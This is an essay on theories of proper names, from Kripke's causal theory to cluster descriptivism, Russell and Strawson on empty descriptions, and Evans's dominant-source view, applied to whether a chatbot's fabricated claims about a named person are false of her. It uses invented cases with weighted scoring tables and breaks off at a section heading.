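# Can a language model hold false beliefs about people if its names refer by description?

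## How could a wrong statement about one person be true of another?

Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers when users ask about people by name. Suppose a user asks about a solicitor, Dana Orwin (an invented example), and the chatbot replies, with no sign of doubt, that Orwin practised in Leeds, took money from a client's account and lost her licence for it. The Orwin the user is about to hire never took a client's money. Most people would say the chatbot has made a false statement about her, and would consider the question settled.

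Suppose that another solicitor, a stranger to both Orwin and the user, did practise in Leeds, take the money and lose her licence. Everything in the reply except the name is true of her. One could call the reply a false statement about Orwin, or a true statement about the other solicitor under the wrong name. These descriptions differ in substance, because a statement about a person is false only if that person lacks the feature it ascribes to her. Anyone who calls the reply false has already taken a view on whom it is about, and the answer to that depends on what connects a name with one person rather than another.

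Philosophers of language worked on that question long before chatbots existed. The *referent* of a name is the person or thing it stands for on an occasion of use. The occasion matters because people share names. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), "Boris" can stand for a former British prime minister or for a friend of the speaker who has never held office. People can usually tell which Boris a speaker means without a theory. Theories of reference agree about nearly all everyday talk, but they disagree when a speaker's information about someone is badly wrong, as in the case of Orwin.

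### What connects a name with a person

John Stuart Mill held that a name has a bearer but no descriptive meaning. Dartmouth may owe its name to its place at the mouth of the Dart, but the town could keep the name if the river changed course. Saul Kripke retells the example in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, and points out that Mill left unexplained how a name is connected to its bearer. Speakers today can't point at Napoleon as they could at someone in the room, so something else has to connect their uses of "Napoleon" with that man.

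Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, apparently independently, proposed that a name is shorthand for a description. For a speaker who uses the name "Napoleon", the description might be something like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". *Descriptivism* is the general view that a name refers to whoever satisfies the descriptions the speaker associates with it. The classical form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, requires that the speaker think of N as the one and only F and that the referent in fact be the one and only F. Speakers need not share a description. Samantha Cameron may think of David Cameron as "my husband" and a stranger may think of him as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, and both descriptions fit the same man.

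If "Aristotle" just meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", however, the sentence "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be a tautology, but historians could in principle discover that he did not. In his 1958 paper "Proper Names", John Searle considered whether names have a logical connection with the characteristics of their bearers and answered "yes, in a loose sort of way" (quoted in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity*, 2012). On the *cluster version* of descriptivism that grew out of this work, the referent does not have to satisfy all the associated descriptions, only enough of them by weight.

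Some descriptivists think the descriptions also give the name's meaning. Others claim only that the descriptions determine whom the name refers to, which is enough to raise the puzzle about Orwin. In Kripke's example, if a speaker's beliefs "about Walter Scott" turn out to be much closer to the truth about Salvador Dalí, the theory implies that the speaker has been referring to Dalí.

Kripke's own account explains reference by where the speaker got the name, whatever the speaker believes about its bearer. A baby is born and her parents call her by a name. They talk about her to friends, other people meet her, and the name passes from person to person in a chain. Someone at the far end may have forgotten who first mentioned her and may know almost nothing about her. In Kripke's example, a man in the street can say only that the physicist Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". That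 description doesn't fit Feynman alone, but the man can still use the name to talk or ask about him.

The *causal theory* is the view that a name refers to whoever stands at the start of the chain of uses from which the speaker acquired it. The speaker's beliefs about that person can therefore all be wrong and still be about that person. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame divide the theory into two parts, how a name first gets its reference and how it keeps it. Kripke calls the first event a baptism. The namer usually points at the thing or is face to face with it, but can also use a description, as the London police may have done when they used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain set of murders. The name keeps its reference because, as Holton (2005) summarises it, each person who learns the name intends to use it for whoever the teacher of the name used it for.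 Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention and has started a new use.

Kripke offered this as a better picture than the descriptivist one, but said it was not yet a set of exact conditions. One of the cases that troubled him resembles a chatbot's invention fairly closely. A teacher who wants an example for a class uses the first name that comes to mind, that of his neighbour George Smith, and announces that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The neighbour is causally connected to the lesson, but Kripke thought it unclear whether the pupils now have a false belief about him, since the teacher was not trying to tell them anything about that man. He contrasted this with a teacher who gives a class a silly account of Newton's achievement. Those pupils do acquire a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him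 before.

### Gödel and Schmidt

The best-known case on which the two theories disagree concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which means that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list them, some arithmetical statements can't be proved or refuted from those axioms. Many people who know his name know only this about him.

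In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke asked his audience to imagine that the incompleteness theorem was proved by a man named Schmidt, not by Gödel. Gödel, a friend of Schmidt's, got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the theorem ever since. Suppose an ordinary speaker who can state the theorem associates "Gödel" only with the description "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". If this speaker says, "Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem", is the statement true?

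Under descriptivism, the speaker's statement that Gödel proved the theorem is true. The description fits only Schmidt, so the speaker's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, who did prove it. The statement could hardly have been false, since the speaker attributed the proof to whoever produced it. Under the causal theory, the statement is false, because the chain of uses runs back through textbooks, colleagues and friends to the man whose family gave him the name, and he stole the proof. The speaker therefore has a false belief about Gödel, even though the same belief would be true of Schmidt.

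Kripke then changed the story so that nobody discovered the theorem. In this version, atoms randomly scattered on a piece of paper formed the proof, and Gödel was lucky enough to be present. Arithmetic is also complete in this version, and the supposed proof contains an error that no one has noticed. The description now fits nobody. According to descriptivism, "Gödel" therefore has no referent in this speaker's use, and the sentence is not about anyone. According to the causal theory, the name still refers to Gödel, and the sentence is still false of him. Kripke thought the causal verdicts were obviously right, though whether his stories refute descriptivism is a separate question.

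Applied to Orwin's case, the stories show which facts about the chatbot matter to each theory. If the name in the reply refers as the descriptivist supposes, and the only descriptions attached to it are the Leeds practice, the theft and the lost licence, the reply is true of the other solicitor. If a chain of uses leads from the reply back to Orwin, it is false of her. Whether either condition holds depends on facts about language models that nobody can learn from the printed answer.

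### Words, speakers and beliefs

A wrong statement about one person can also be true of another even if descriptivism is false. Suppose two men see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." Kripke uses this case to distinguish two kinds of reference. The *semantic referent* of a name is the person it names in the shared language, here Jones. The *speaker's referent* is the person the speaker has in mind and means to single out, who is in some sense Smith. If Jones is asleep indoors, "Jones is raking the leaves" is false, but the men are right that the person they see is raking leaves. They would withdraw the statement if they learned of their mistake.

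Kripke returned to the contrast in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* derive it from a more general distinction, which Kripke took from Paul Grice, between what words mean and what someone means by them. "The cops are around the corner" describes where the police are, but a speaker may use it to mean "it's time to leave". Kripke was tentatively inclined to think that a sentence's truth depends on the semantic referent, and that the speaker's referent belongs to the study of how people use sentences. If so, the chatbot's reply could be a false English sentence about Orwin even if the system in some sense had the other solicitor "in mind". The distinction does not settle whether a chatbot has anyone in mind.

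Producing a sentence is also different from believing it. An actor speaks lines without believing them, and a typing error can turn a true sentence into a libel that nobody believes. Kripke observed that even sincerely saying "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" does not by itself show that someone believes this of Gödel, because they must also be referring to Gödel. When a chatbot makes an accusation, there are therefore two questions about whom it concerns. One is whom the name "Dana Orwin" refers to in the English sentence on the user's screen. The other is whom the state inside the model that led to that sentence is about, if that state counts as a belief at all. The two questions might have different answers.

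### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). The network consists of a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To make a chatbot, they train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which answers are better. When a user asks about Orwin, the system picks a token, adds it to the text, computes the probabilities again, and repeats this until the reply is complete. This basic procedure doesn't include checking a register of solicitors, though many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues.

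*Hallucination* is the usual name for fluent output that is false or that no source supports. Examples include a wrong date of birth, a citation to an article that does not exist, and a summary that adds something missing from the document. One kind is the *fabricated claim*, a specific claim about a person that a model produces without any source supporting it. The accusation against Orwin may be a fabricated claim. Or a newspaper may have printed the story about her by mistake and the model repeated the error, which many people would hesitate to call hallucination. A third possibility is that the model joined her name to an accurate report about another Dana Orwin. The reply would read the same in each case, but a causal theorist will care how the name and the accusation came together.

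### What depends on the referent

If we say that a model has a false belief about Orwin when it confidently misreports her career, we assume that the model has beliefs and that this one is about her. If the relevant state is about the other solicitor, the model is wrong about the name but right about the theft. If the state is about no one, it is hard to see what the false belief would be about.

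The assumption also affects judgments of honesty. Honesty here means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true, so a sincere speaker with bad information can be honest without being truthful. To judge whether a chatbot's accusation was honest, one would have to compare the sentence with the belief behind it, which makes little sense until it is clear whom each is about.

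Orwin is concerned about her reputation. The user reads the reply and hires someone else, so she loses the work whichever theory of names is correct. If she complains, the company that runs the chatbot might answer that the statement was true of another woman, or was never about any real person. A court would then have to decide whether either answer is a defence.

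## Which errors stay false if a name refers to whoever fits its descriptions?

On a descriptivist reading, the accusation against Dana Orwin was true of another solicitor because every distinguishing detail in the reply belonged to that other woman. But most wrong answers about people get some details right and others wrong, so a descriptivist has to say how many of the details a person must fit before the name refers to her. If she must fit all of them, nobody can hold a false belief about a person they name, because a single mistake would leave the name referring to someone else or to no one. The cluster version weights the details and requires her to fit only enough of them by weight, so a speaker can make some mistakes and still refer to her.

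### The cluster theory in six theses

Kripke wanted to refute the cluster theory, and to do so he stated it more exactly, he thought, than its own advocates had. In *Naming and Necessity* he divides it into six theses about a speaker and a name. In paraphrase:

1. A cluster of properties goes with the name, namely everything the speaker believes about its bearer.
2. The speaker believes that one of these properties, or several together, single out exactly one individual.
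3. If one object alone has most of the properties, or a weighted most, that object is the referent.
4. If the vote produces no such object, the name does not refer.
5. The speaker knows *a priori*, meaning without evidence from observation, that if the bearer exists it has most of the properties.
6. It is also a necessary truth that the bearer, if it exists, has most of them.

Kripke accepted the first thesis because it is only a definition, and thought the other five were false. A descriptivist who thinks descriptions determine a name's referent but do not give its meaning can drop the sixth. Kripke also required that the properties not depend on already knowing whom the name refers to. For example, identifying Einstein as the discoverer of relativity, and relativity as Einstein's theory, is circular.

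Kripke uses the "vote" in the fourth thesis to describe how the properties combine. He read the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson as giving every property an equal vote, however trivial. Kripke found it more plausible that some properties count for more, as some shareholders hold more stock, and that an irrelevant property has a weight of 0. He pointed out that a real theory would have to specify the weights, which the theses don't do.

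### How much a speaker can get wrong

We can turn the third and fourth theses into a rule. Each description, D1 to Dn, has a weight of 0 or more, and the weights add up to 1. (These weights measure how much each description matters to the reference. They are not neural network weights.) A person's score is the total weight of the descriptions that are true of them. The referent is the single highest scorer, as long as that score reaches a threshold t. If two people tie for first place, or nobody reaches t, the name has no referent.

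Kripke's word "most" suggests a threshold t of about a half, but the rule works for any t above 0 and up to 1. His third thesis leaves unclear who the name refers to when two people each fit most of the descriptions, which can happen because many people can live in the same city or do the same job. The rule selects whichever of them fits better.

A limit on error follows directly. Suppose the name refers to a person r. Then r's score is at least t. The weights add up to 1, so whatever weight does not belong to true descriptions belongs to false ones:

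weight of the descriptions false of r = 1 − score of r ≤ 1 − t

If a name refers to whoever fits at least half of the speaker's descriptions by weight (t = 0.5), up to half of them by weight can be false. At t = 0.8, up to a fifth can be false. At t = 1, the person must fit every description that carries any weight, so none of those can be false.

For a language model, the natural candidates for D1 to Dn are its *stored descriptions*, the claims about a named person that it would make consistently across wordings and contexts because of what training left in the network. A claim that the model makes up once and would not repeat is not a stored description, so the limit does not apply to it. The limit also does not apply to descriptions of weight 0. Because it limits the weight of errors, not their number, a speaker with one important description right could have thirty minor ones wrong.

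A description that weighs more than 1 − t has to be true of the referent, if there is one, because the false descriptions can weigh at most 1 − t in total. Kripke complained about an extreme case. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. For a speaker who knows Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms, that description has all the weight, so the theory makes "Peano discovered the axioms" trivially true when it should express a misconception.

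The rule also favors speakers by making a name refer to the person about whom they are least wrong. A person's score and the weight of the speaker's errors about that person always add up to 1, so whoever has the highest score also has the lowest weight of errors.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*, Searle required only that some description in the cluster be true of the referent, rather than a majority. Almost everything the speaker believes about the referent could then be false, but such a weak condition will seldom single out one person.

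### Three versions of Mara Lind

In an invented example, a chatbot has five stored descriptions under the name "Mara Lind", and a user asks it about a Mara Lind who hosts a radio programme in Tromsø. The threshold is 0.5. The table shows whom each description is true of in three versions of the story. No third person scores as high as Mara in any version.

| Description | Weight | Case A | Case B | Case C |
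|---|---|---|---|---|
| hosts a radio programme | 0.2 | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| lives in Tromsø | 0.2 | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| wrote a certain book | 0.3 | Mara | namesake | neither |
| birth year 1970 | 0.1 | Mara | namesake | neither |
| has a fraud conviction | 0.2 | neither | namesake | neither |
| **Mara's score** | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Namesake's score** | | – | 0.6 | – |

In case A, only the claim that Mara was convicted is untrue. That error weighs 0.2, well inside the limit of 0.5, so Mara scores 0.8 and the name still refers to her. The claim is therefore false of her. A causal theorist would agree, and so would nearly everyone else.

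In case B, the book, the birth year and the conviction all belong to another woman called Mara Lind. The descriptions that fit her have a total weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for those that fit the radio host, so the name refers to her. This is *reference shift*, where the descriptions pick out someone other than the person ordinarily called by the name, in this case the radio host the user asked about. The accusation is now true, but the chatbot is wrong about the radio programme and the city. Those descriptions fit the radio host, whereas the namesake has never worked in radio and lives elsewhere. The theory therefore reduces the weight of the false descriptions from 0.6 to 0.4 but does not eliminate error.

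In case C, the book, birth year and conviction that the model associates with the name come from no one's life. Mara scores 0.4 and nobody reaches 0.5. This is *reference failure*, where the descriptions pick out no one, or no single person. Kripke notes that under the cluster theory a speaker can know that if not enough of the properties fit anyone, the bearer of the name does not exist. So anyone who used the name with exactly these five descriptions would be right to say "Mara Lind does not exist", even though Mara exists and was on the air in Tromsø at the time.

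The threshold t affects whether the accusation is false of Mara in cases A and C, but not in case B. In case A, the accusation is false of her unless t is above 0.8. Above 0.8 the name refers to nobody, so a descriptivist who insists on t = 1 has to say that a biography with a single wrong detail is about nobody. In case C, lowering t to 0.4 makes Mara the referent again, so the accusation is false of her. In case B, her namesake always scores higher than she does, so the name refers to the namesake or, if t is above 0.6, to nobody.

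This result depends on the weights, though. If 0.15 is moved from the book to the city, Mara has the higher score, 0.55 to 0.45, so the name refers to her and the accusation is false. Since Kripke's theses leave the weights open, a descriptivist who thinks the accusation is true in case B needs to explain why the book should count for more than the city.

### Can an accusation help to choose its own subject?

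In case B, the conviction is the claim whose truth is in question, but it also supplies 0.2 of the 0.6 that makes the namesake the claim's subject. If we leave it out, Mara matches the radio programme and the city, worth 0.4, and the namesake matches the book and the birth year, also worth 0.4. Dividing by the remaining 0.8, so that the weights again add up to 1, gives each of them 0.5. Both reach the threshold and neither scores higher, so the name has no referent and the accusation is no longer true of anyone.

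Strawson discussed a tie of this kind in 1959, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined asking a group of speakers to write down the main facts about Socrates and combining their lists. If half of the facts turned out to be true of one man and half of another, he thought, the question of whether a given statement about Socrates was true would have no straightforward answer. The statement might be true of the first man and not of the second, but it would be neither true nor false of Socrates without qualification, since there would be no such person.

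Leaving out the conviction also changes case C, but in the other direction. Mara's 0.4 is now half of what remains, which is just enough for the name to refer to her, so the accusation is false.

So it matters a good deal whether a claim can help determine whom it is about. Kripke's first thesis includes everything the speaker believes, and irrelevant beliefs can then be excluded by giving them a weight of 0. But a descriptivist needs a reason to exclude the fraud conviction other than disliking the result. One reason is that the user asked about Mara Lind before anyone had mentioned fraud, so the chatbot seems to be adding a claim about a person already under discussion rather than helping to settle who she is.

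In other cases, a crime does determine whom a name refers to. If we could not use the murders to determine whom "Jack the Ripper" refers to, nothing would connect that name with anyone. Kripke's Gödel story also depends on using the claim being assessed in this way. His speaker has only one description, so if we exclude it when assessing "Gödel proved the theorem", no description is left to make "Gödel" refer to Schmidt and the sentence true.

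One possible general rule is that no claim helps determine its own subject. Applied to case B, this rule gives a strange result, because five sentences that start with the same name would not share a subject. Three would be about the namesake, one about Mara and one about nobody. With the radio programme left out, the namesake leads by 0.75 to 0.25, so "Mara Lind hosts a radio programme" is false of the namesake. The same goes for living in Tromsø. With the book left out, Mara leads by about 0.57 to 0.43, and the claim about the book is false of Mara. With the birth year left out, the namesake leads again, and the claim about the birth year is true of the namesake. The claim about the conviction is about nobody, as before.

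In a note to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke reports a milder version of this idea, on which "Gödel" refers to Gödel when we say that Gödel proved the theorem, but to the theorem's real author when we say that Gödel used a diagonal argument (a standard technique in logic) at some step of the proof. Kripke saw no need for such an ambiguity and compared the case to the men who mistake Smith for Jones. The speaker may be mainly interested in whoever wrote the proof, but "Gödel" names Gödel in both sentences.

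It is more sensible to exclude the accusation from the whole biography, so that all five sentences are about the same person or about no one. This treats the name consistently and fits the order in which the user and the chatbot spoke. The accusation is then not true in any of the cases, because it is false of Mara in cases A and C and about no one in case B.

### When the descriptions fit nobody

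If "Mara Lind" refers to no one in case C, it is unclear whether the sentence "Mara Lind has a fraud conviction" is false or defective in some other way. Philosophers have mostly argued about this kind of reference failure using descriptions, above all "the present King of France", which fits no one because France has no king.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that a sentence of the form "the F is G" is false if there is no F or more than one. He analyzed it as two claims, that there is exactly one F and that it is G, so the sentence is false if either claim is. For example, "The author of *Waverley* was a man" becomes "one and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that one was a man".

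This helped Russell with a puzzle about denials. If one person says the present King of France is bald and another denies it, one of them ought to be right. But France has no king, so he is neither among the things that are bald nor among the things that are not. On Russell's analysis, the denial has two readings. It is false if it means that France has exactly one king and he is not bald. It is true if it means only that the claim "France has exactly one king, and he is bald" is false.

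Strawson disagreed in 1950. According to PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions*, he held that someone who says "The F is G" presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is an F, rather than asserting it. If there is no F, the sentence is neither true nor false. On this view, the denial "The King of France is not bald" is also neither true nor false, because it too presupposes that there is a king.

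Both accounts are about descriptions, and which one applies to names depends on what a descriptivist thinks the descriptions do. If they give the name's meaning, Russell's analysis applies almost unchanged. "Mara Lind has a fraud conviction" then means roughly that exactly one person fits enough of the cluster and that this person has a fraud conviction, which is false in case C. If the descriptions only determine who the name refers to, the name may contribute nothing to the sentence except that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Vulcan", Urbain Le Verrier's name for a planet that turned out not to exist. If names work in this second way, "Vulcan" contributes nothing, and a sentence about Vulcan may make no claim that could be true or false, which is close to Strawson's view.

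A fabricated court case is a purer example than Mara, because its name doesn't ordinarily stand for any real case. The blogger anotherpanacea's *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses *Matter of Bourguignon*, a nonexistent case cited by a language model. A lawyer named Lee put the citation in a brief, and it took up a court's time. Suppose the brief said that *Bourguignon* held that some deadline was flexible. Russell would call that statement false because there is no such case, while Strawson would call it neither true nor false because it presupposes that the case exists.

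Strawson's answer is a poor excuse for the lawyer. It moves the mistake from what she asserted to what she presupposed, and anyone who checks a legal database can see that the presupposition is false. The sentence "There is a case called *Matter of Bourguignon*" is false on either account. anotherpanacea leans towards Russell and adds that the citation, though it wasn't about anything, had enough of the standard form of a legal authority for people to act on it before anyone found out that the case didn't exist.

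A citation can go wrong in the same three ways as a biography. It gives the names of the parties, a volume and page, a court, a year and a ruling. If only the ruling is wrong, the citation makes a false claim about a real case, as in A. If the party names come from one case and most of the other details from another, the citation may refer to the second case, as in B. *Bourguignon* is like C. The weight given to each detail matters here too. A librarian who cares only about the volume and page will find whatever case is printed there, and could say that the lawyer cited that case and got nearly everything about it wrong.

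People's judgments don't consistently fit Russell's view or Strawson's. PhilPapers notes that many people find it plausible that "The King of France is bald" lacks a truth value, but far less plausible that "The King of France is sitting in that chair" does. One can look at the chair and see that he isn't there. Fabricated cases show the same contrast. Someone who hears that *Bourguignon* was wisely decided may not know what to say, but "*Bourguignon* begins on page 410 of this volume" seems plainly false to someone who opens the volume and finds something else there. Many fabricated claims about people are more like the claim about page 410, since they mention a court, a date or an employer whose records someone could check.

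Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, quotes Russell's reply that how to use "false" here is "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer grants that this may be so but doesn't find it very helpful, since Russell and Strawson surely disagreed about something substantive. One practical difference is in how to correct fabricated claims. Suppose the chatbot later tells the user "It is not the case that Mara Lind has a fraud conviction", and the name still fails to refer. Russell can count this correction as true, but on Strawson's account neither the correction nor the original accusation has a truth value. Neither account makes the accusation true, and a chatbot that produces it has not been truthful.

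### Why inventions seldom fit exactly one person

A fabricated claim can be true of someone else only if the descriptions pick out exactly one other person. If two people fit the descriptions equally well, the name refers to no one, just as if nobody fit them. Kripke explains the descriptivist's reasoning: there seem to be no grounds for saying that the speaker means one rather than the other.

Case C included the assumption that no stranger scored as high as Mara. Without that assumption, anyone who lives in Tromsø, was born in 1970 and has a fraud conviction scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, which beats Mara's 0.4 and reaches the threshold. If there is exactly one such person, the rule makes them the referent, even if they have never met Mara and do not share her name.

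An invented description tends to fit several people if it is vague and nobody if it is detailed. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a country has 5 million adults, of whom one in 70 lives in Tromsø, one in 60 has the stated birth year and one in 500 has a fraud conviction. If these facts are independent, we should expect about 2.4 people to fit all three, and the chance that exactly one does is about 22 per cent. Usually several people will fit equally well. If the description also says that the fraud was against a charity, and this is true of one in a hundred people with fraud convictions, the expected number falls to 0.024 and the chance of exactly one falls to about 2 per cent. Even if the details were just specific enough to make the expected number 1, the chance would be only about 37 per cent.

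Most descriptivists would not want the name to refer to the dentist, and they can exclude him by adding "bears the name Mara Lind" to the cluster and weighting it heavily. This needn't be circular. Kripke allowed that someone could decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name, and the name recorded for a person in a population register is a similar fact. A description such as "the person my sources call Mara Lind" raises further questions. With the name in the cluster, the only other serious candidates are other people called Mara Lind, which makes an accidental match with an invented life less likely still.

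A biography merged from the records of two real people does not depend on luck in this way, because the second person's details all come from one life. Its errors can therefore be true of someone else, but only if the second person's details outweigh the first's. If only the conviction in Mara's biography came from her namesake, the name would still refer to Mara, by 0.8 to 0.2, or by 0.7 to 0.3 if the birth year also came from the namesake. The accusation becomes true only if the namesake's book is included as well, and by then most of the biography, by weight, is about the namesake. A biography that is mostly Mara's but includes someone else's crime is false of Mara under the cluster theory as well.

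## Do people's mistakes show that this theory of names is wrong?

Under the cluster version, a speaker can be wrong about someone only if enough of the speaker's other descriptions (by weight) fit that person. Many real speakers don't meet that condition. Kripke often used to hear that Einstein's most famous achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. If that is all someone has heard about Einstein, none of their descriptions fits him, yet most of us would say they have a false belief about him.

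### The arguments from error and ignorance

Kripke's main objection to descriptivism is the *argument from error*. Applied to Peano and Dedekind, it runs:

1. If the cluster version is right, a speaker's "Peano" refers to whoever fits enough of the speaker's descriptions by weight.
2. Many speakers have only one description for the name, "the discoverer of the axioms", and it fits Dedekind.
3. So if the cluster version is right, these speakers refer to Dedekind, and "Peano discovered the axioms" is true when they say it.
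4. But they refer to Peano, and what they say is false of him.
5. So the cluster version is wrong.

The second premise is hard to deny if Kripke has the history right, so the argument depends on the fourth. The best evidence for the fourth premise is how people respond to correction. A student who learns about Dedekind will normally say "I was wrong about Peano", and would sound odd saying "So I was talking about Dedekind all along". If the student had asked when Peano died, the right answer would have been the date of Peano's death, not Dedekind's.

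In *Naming and Necessity* Kripke adds Columbus, whom people describe as the first man to realize that the earth was round, or as the first European to land in the western hemisphere. Probably neither is true. If those descriptions determined whom the name refers to, people who use it would be talking about some ancient Greek or some Norseman. In the Einstein example, *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of Notre Dame lecture notes, treats Oppenheimer as the man who fits "inventor of the bomb", which would make this a reference shift. Kripke suspected that perhaps nobody deserves the title, which would make it a reference failure. The cluster version does not make "Einstein invented the bomb" false of Einstein on either reading.

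Strawson pooled the beliefs of a whole community, which lets an ill-informed speaker still refer to the right person as long as other people know better. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any group can be wrong, including experts. According to Kripke, biblical scholars think that Jonah really existed, though they don't think that a fish swallowed him or even that he preached in Nineveh.

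The *argument from ignorance* concerns people who know too little about someone to single him out by description. Most people who have heard of Cicero think of him only as a famous Roman orator, and they don't suppose that Rome had only one. That description fits several men, so under the cluster version their "Cicero" should refer to nobody. Yet they can ask when Cicero died and get an answer about the right man.

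### Descriptions that mention other speakers

One reply is to replace "the man who proved the theorem" with "the man most people think proved the theorem". In the story about Schmidt's stolen proof, this description correctly picks out Gödel. Kripke had two objections. First, this kind of description can still pick out the wrong person. Suppose most people now credit the axioms to Dedekind, but one speaker still credits them to Peano. "The man most people credit with the axioms" fits Dedekind, but the speaker's outdated belief is about Peano. Second, if everyone identifies Gödel as the man to whom everyone attributes the theorem, nobody has said who that man is.

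Strawson suggested in a footnote that one speaker's reference could rely on another's. I might mean by "Gödel" the man Jones calls "Gödel", so long as Jones has some independent way of identifying him. Kripke replied that people forget where they heard a name, or misremember. In his example, a speaker learned "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the orator, but later thinks he learned it from Jones. Jones has never heard of the orator and uses the name for a German spy. The description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'" therefore picks out the spy, although the speaker has been talking about the orator.

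John Searle used the idea of borrowed reference in *Intentionality* (1983) to argue that Kripke's speakers have more descriptions than Kripke recognized. Someone who can state only one fact about Gödel also has another description, roughly "the man whom the people I got the name from call Gödel". If it turns out that Schmidt proved the theorem, the speaker can still use this description to refer to Gödel.

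Searle thought that other descriptions could sometimes outweigh the reserve description. He imagined that Herodotus misheard the croaking of a pet frog called Thales, and that this is why we believe in a philosopher of that name who held that all is water. In that case, he thought, we would not have been talking about a frog, so "a Greek philosopher" must still count for something. This verdict is sensible, but the reply has a weakness. Unless Searle can say in advance when each description counts, he can adjust the weights to fit whatever verdict we already accept.

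### What happens when speakers defer

According to *deferential descriptivism*, a name N refers to whoever fits the description "the person my sources call N". Frederick Kroon, David Lewis and Frank Jackson defended a closely related view, causal descriptivism, which includes Kripke's chain in the description. Jackson argued in "Reference and Description Revisited" (1998) that Kripke's own method supports this. Readers of the Gödel story can say whom the name refers to once they know the facts, so they must already have some grasp of what connects names with people. A descriptivist can use whatever they grasp as the description.

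Kripke anticipated something like this. In a note, he credited Robert Nozick with the point that if someone could state a theory of reference without using the notion of reference, a description theory would be trivially true, because the description could be "whoever meets the theory's conditions". Kripke doubted that anyone had such a theory, and added that even if someone did, the description would be quite unlike the ones Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

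Kripke's other objections have less force against this version. The description need not name a source, so a speaker who has forgotten that she got the name from Smith, or wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, can still mean "whoever I actually got the name from". Nor is the description circular, provided that the chain ends with someone who could identify the person in another way, such as a parent. Causal theorists such as Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny object instead that the description is unnecessary. A speaker connected to Gödel by the right kind of chain refers to him whether or not she has any thoughts about chains. A young child can talk about her grandmother by name without any idea of how names get their reference. The descriptivist can reply that the child's knowledge is tacit, like her knowledge of grammar, but this makes it harder to say what the theory adds to Kripke's.

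For the puzzle about chatbots, it matters more that the two theories now agree about whom the name refers to. The three versions of Mara Lind's biography show how little deference this takes. Suppose that we add "the person my sources call Mara Lind" to the cluster, that the sources use the name only for the radio host, and that we shrink the other weights in proportion so that the total is still 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the scores in the two difficult cases are:

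| Weight of the deferential description | Mara, case B | Namesake, case B | Mara, case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In both cases the threshold is a weight of one sixth. Above that, the name refers to Mara, and the accusation of fraud is false of her. If the deferential description has more than half the weight, the name refers to her even if all the other descriptions are wrong. The same is true of Peano and Einstein, so ordinary mistakes about them again count as false beliefs.

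This result depends on the sources using the name for one person. If some use "Mara Lind" for the radio host and others use it for the namesake, the deferential description fits no single person and can't break the tie. A speaker could narrow the description to "the person this user calls Mara Lind", which would favor the radio host again.

So the puzzle arises only if descriptivism includes little or no deference. Only then can a reply that is wrong about Dana Orwin be true of another solicitor because the details fit that solicitor. The argument from error is strongest against this version, which implies that people who misdescribe Peano are correctly describing Dedekind. A descriptivist can avoid that result by adding deference, but enough deference to get Peano right also removes the puzzle.

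Kripke allowed that a speaker could decide to use "Gödel" to mean the man who proved the theorem, whoever he is, and stick to it. When that speaker used the name, it would refer to Schmidt if Schmidt had proved the theorem. Kripke claimed that most of us don't use names this way, which leaves open whether some unusual speaker does.

### Evans and Madagascar

Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's chains also had a problem. His example in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) was "Madagascar", which, according to the history he relied on, once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood sailors' reports and used the name for the island. He meant to use it as his informants did, so he met Kripke's condition for passing on a reference, yet "Madagascar" now names the island. Kripke accepted that such shifts occur, and thought the established use for the island overrides the older connection.

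Evans proposed that a name usually refers to the *dominant source* of the information speakers associate with it, the person or thing that most of the important information came from. Information can come from someone without being true of them. What people believe about the discoverer of Peano's axioms came from Peano's publications, so he can be the source of that information even though it is true of Dedekind. Similarly, the belief that Gödel proved the theorem came from Gödel's claim that he did. Today's beliefs about Madagascar come from the island.

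On Evans's account, a name's reference can shift because records were mixed up, but not because a stranger happens to match the description. The cluster version treats these two cases alike. Suppose that in case B the book, the birth year and the conviction all came from records about the namesake. She may then be the dominant source, and the accusation may be true of her. (This isn't certain, because Evans did not think that dominance was just a matter of counting facts.) A stranger who happens to match an invented biography is not the source of any of it. In case C, the only details that came from anyone's life are the radio programme and the city, which came from Mara's, so she is the best candidate and the accusation is false of her.

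### Asking people about Gödel

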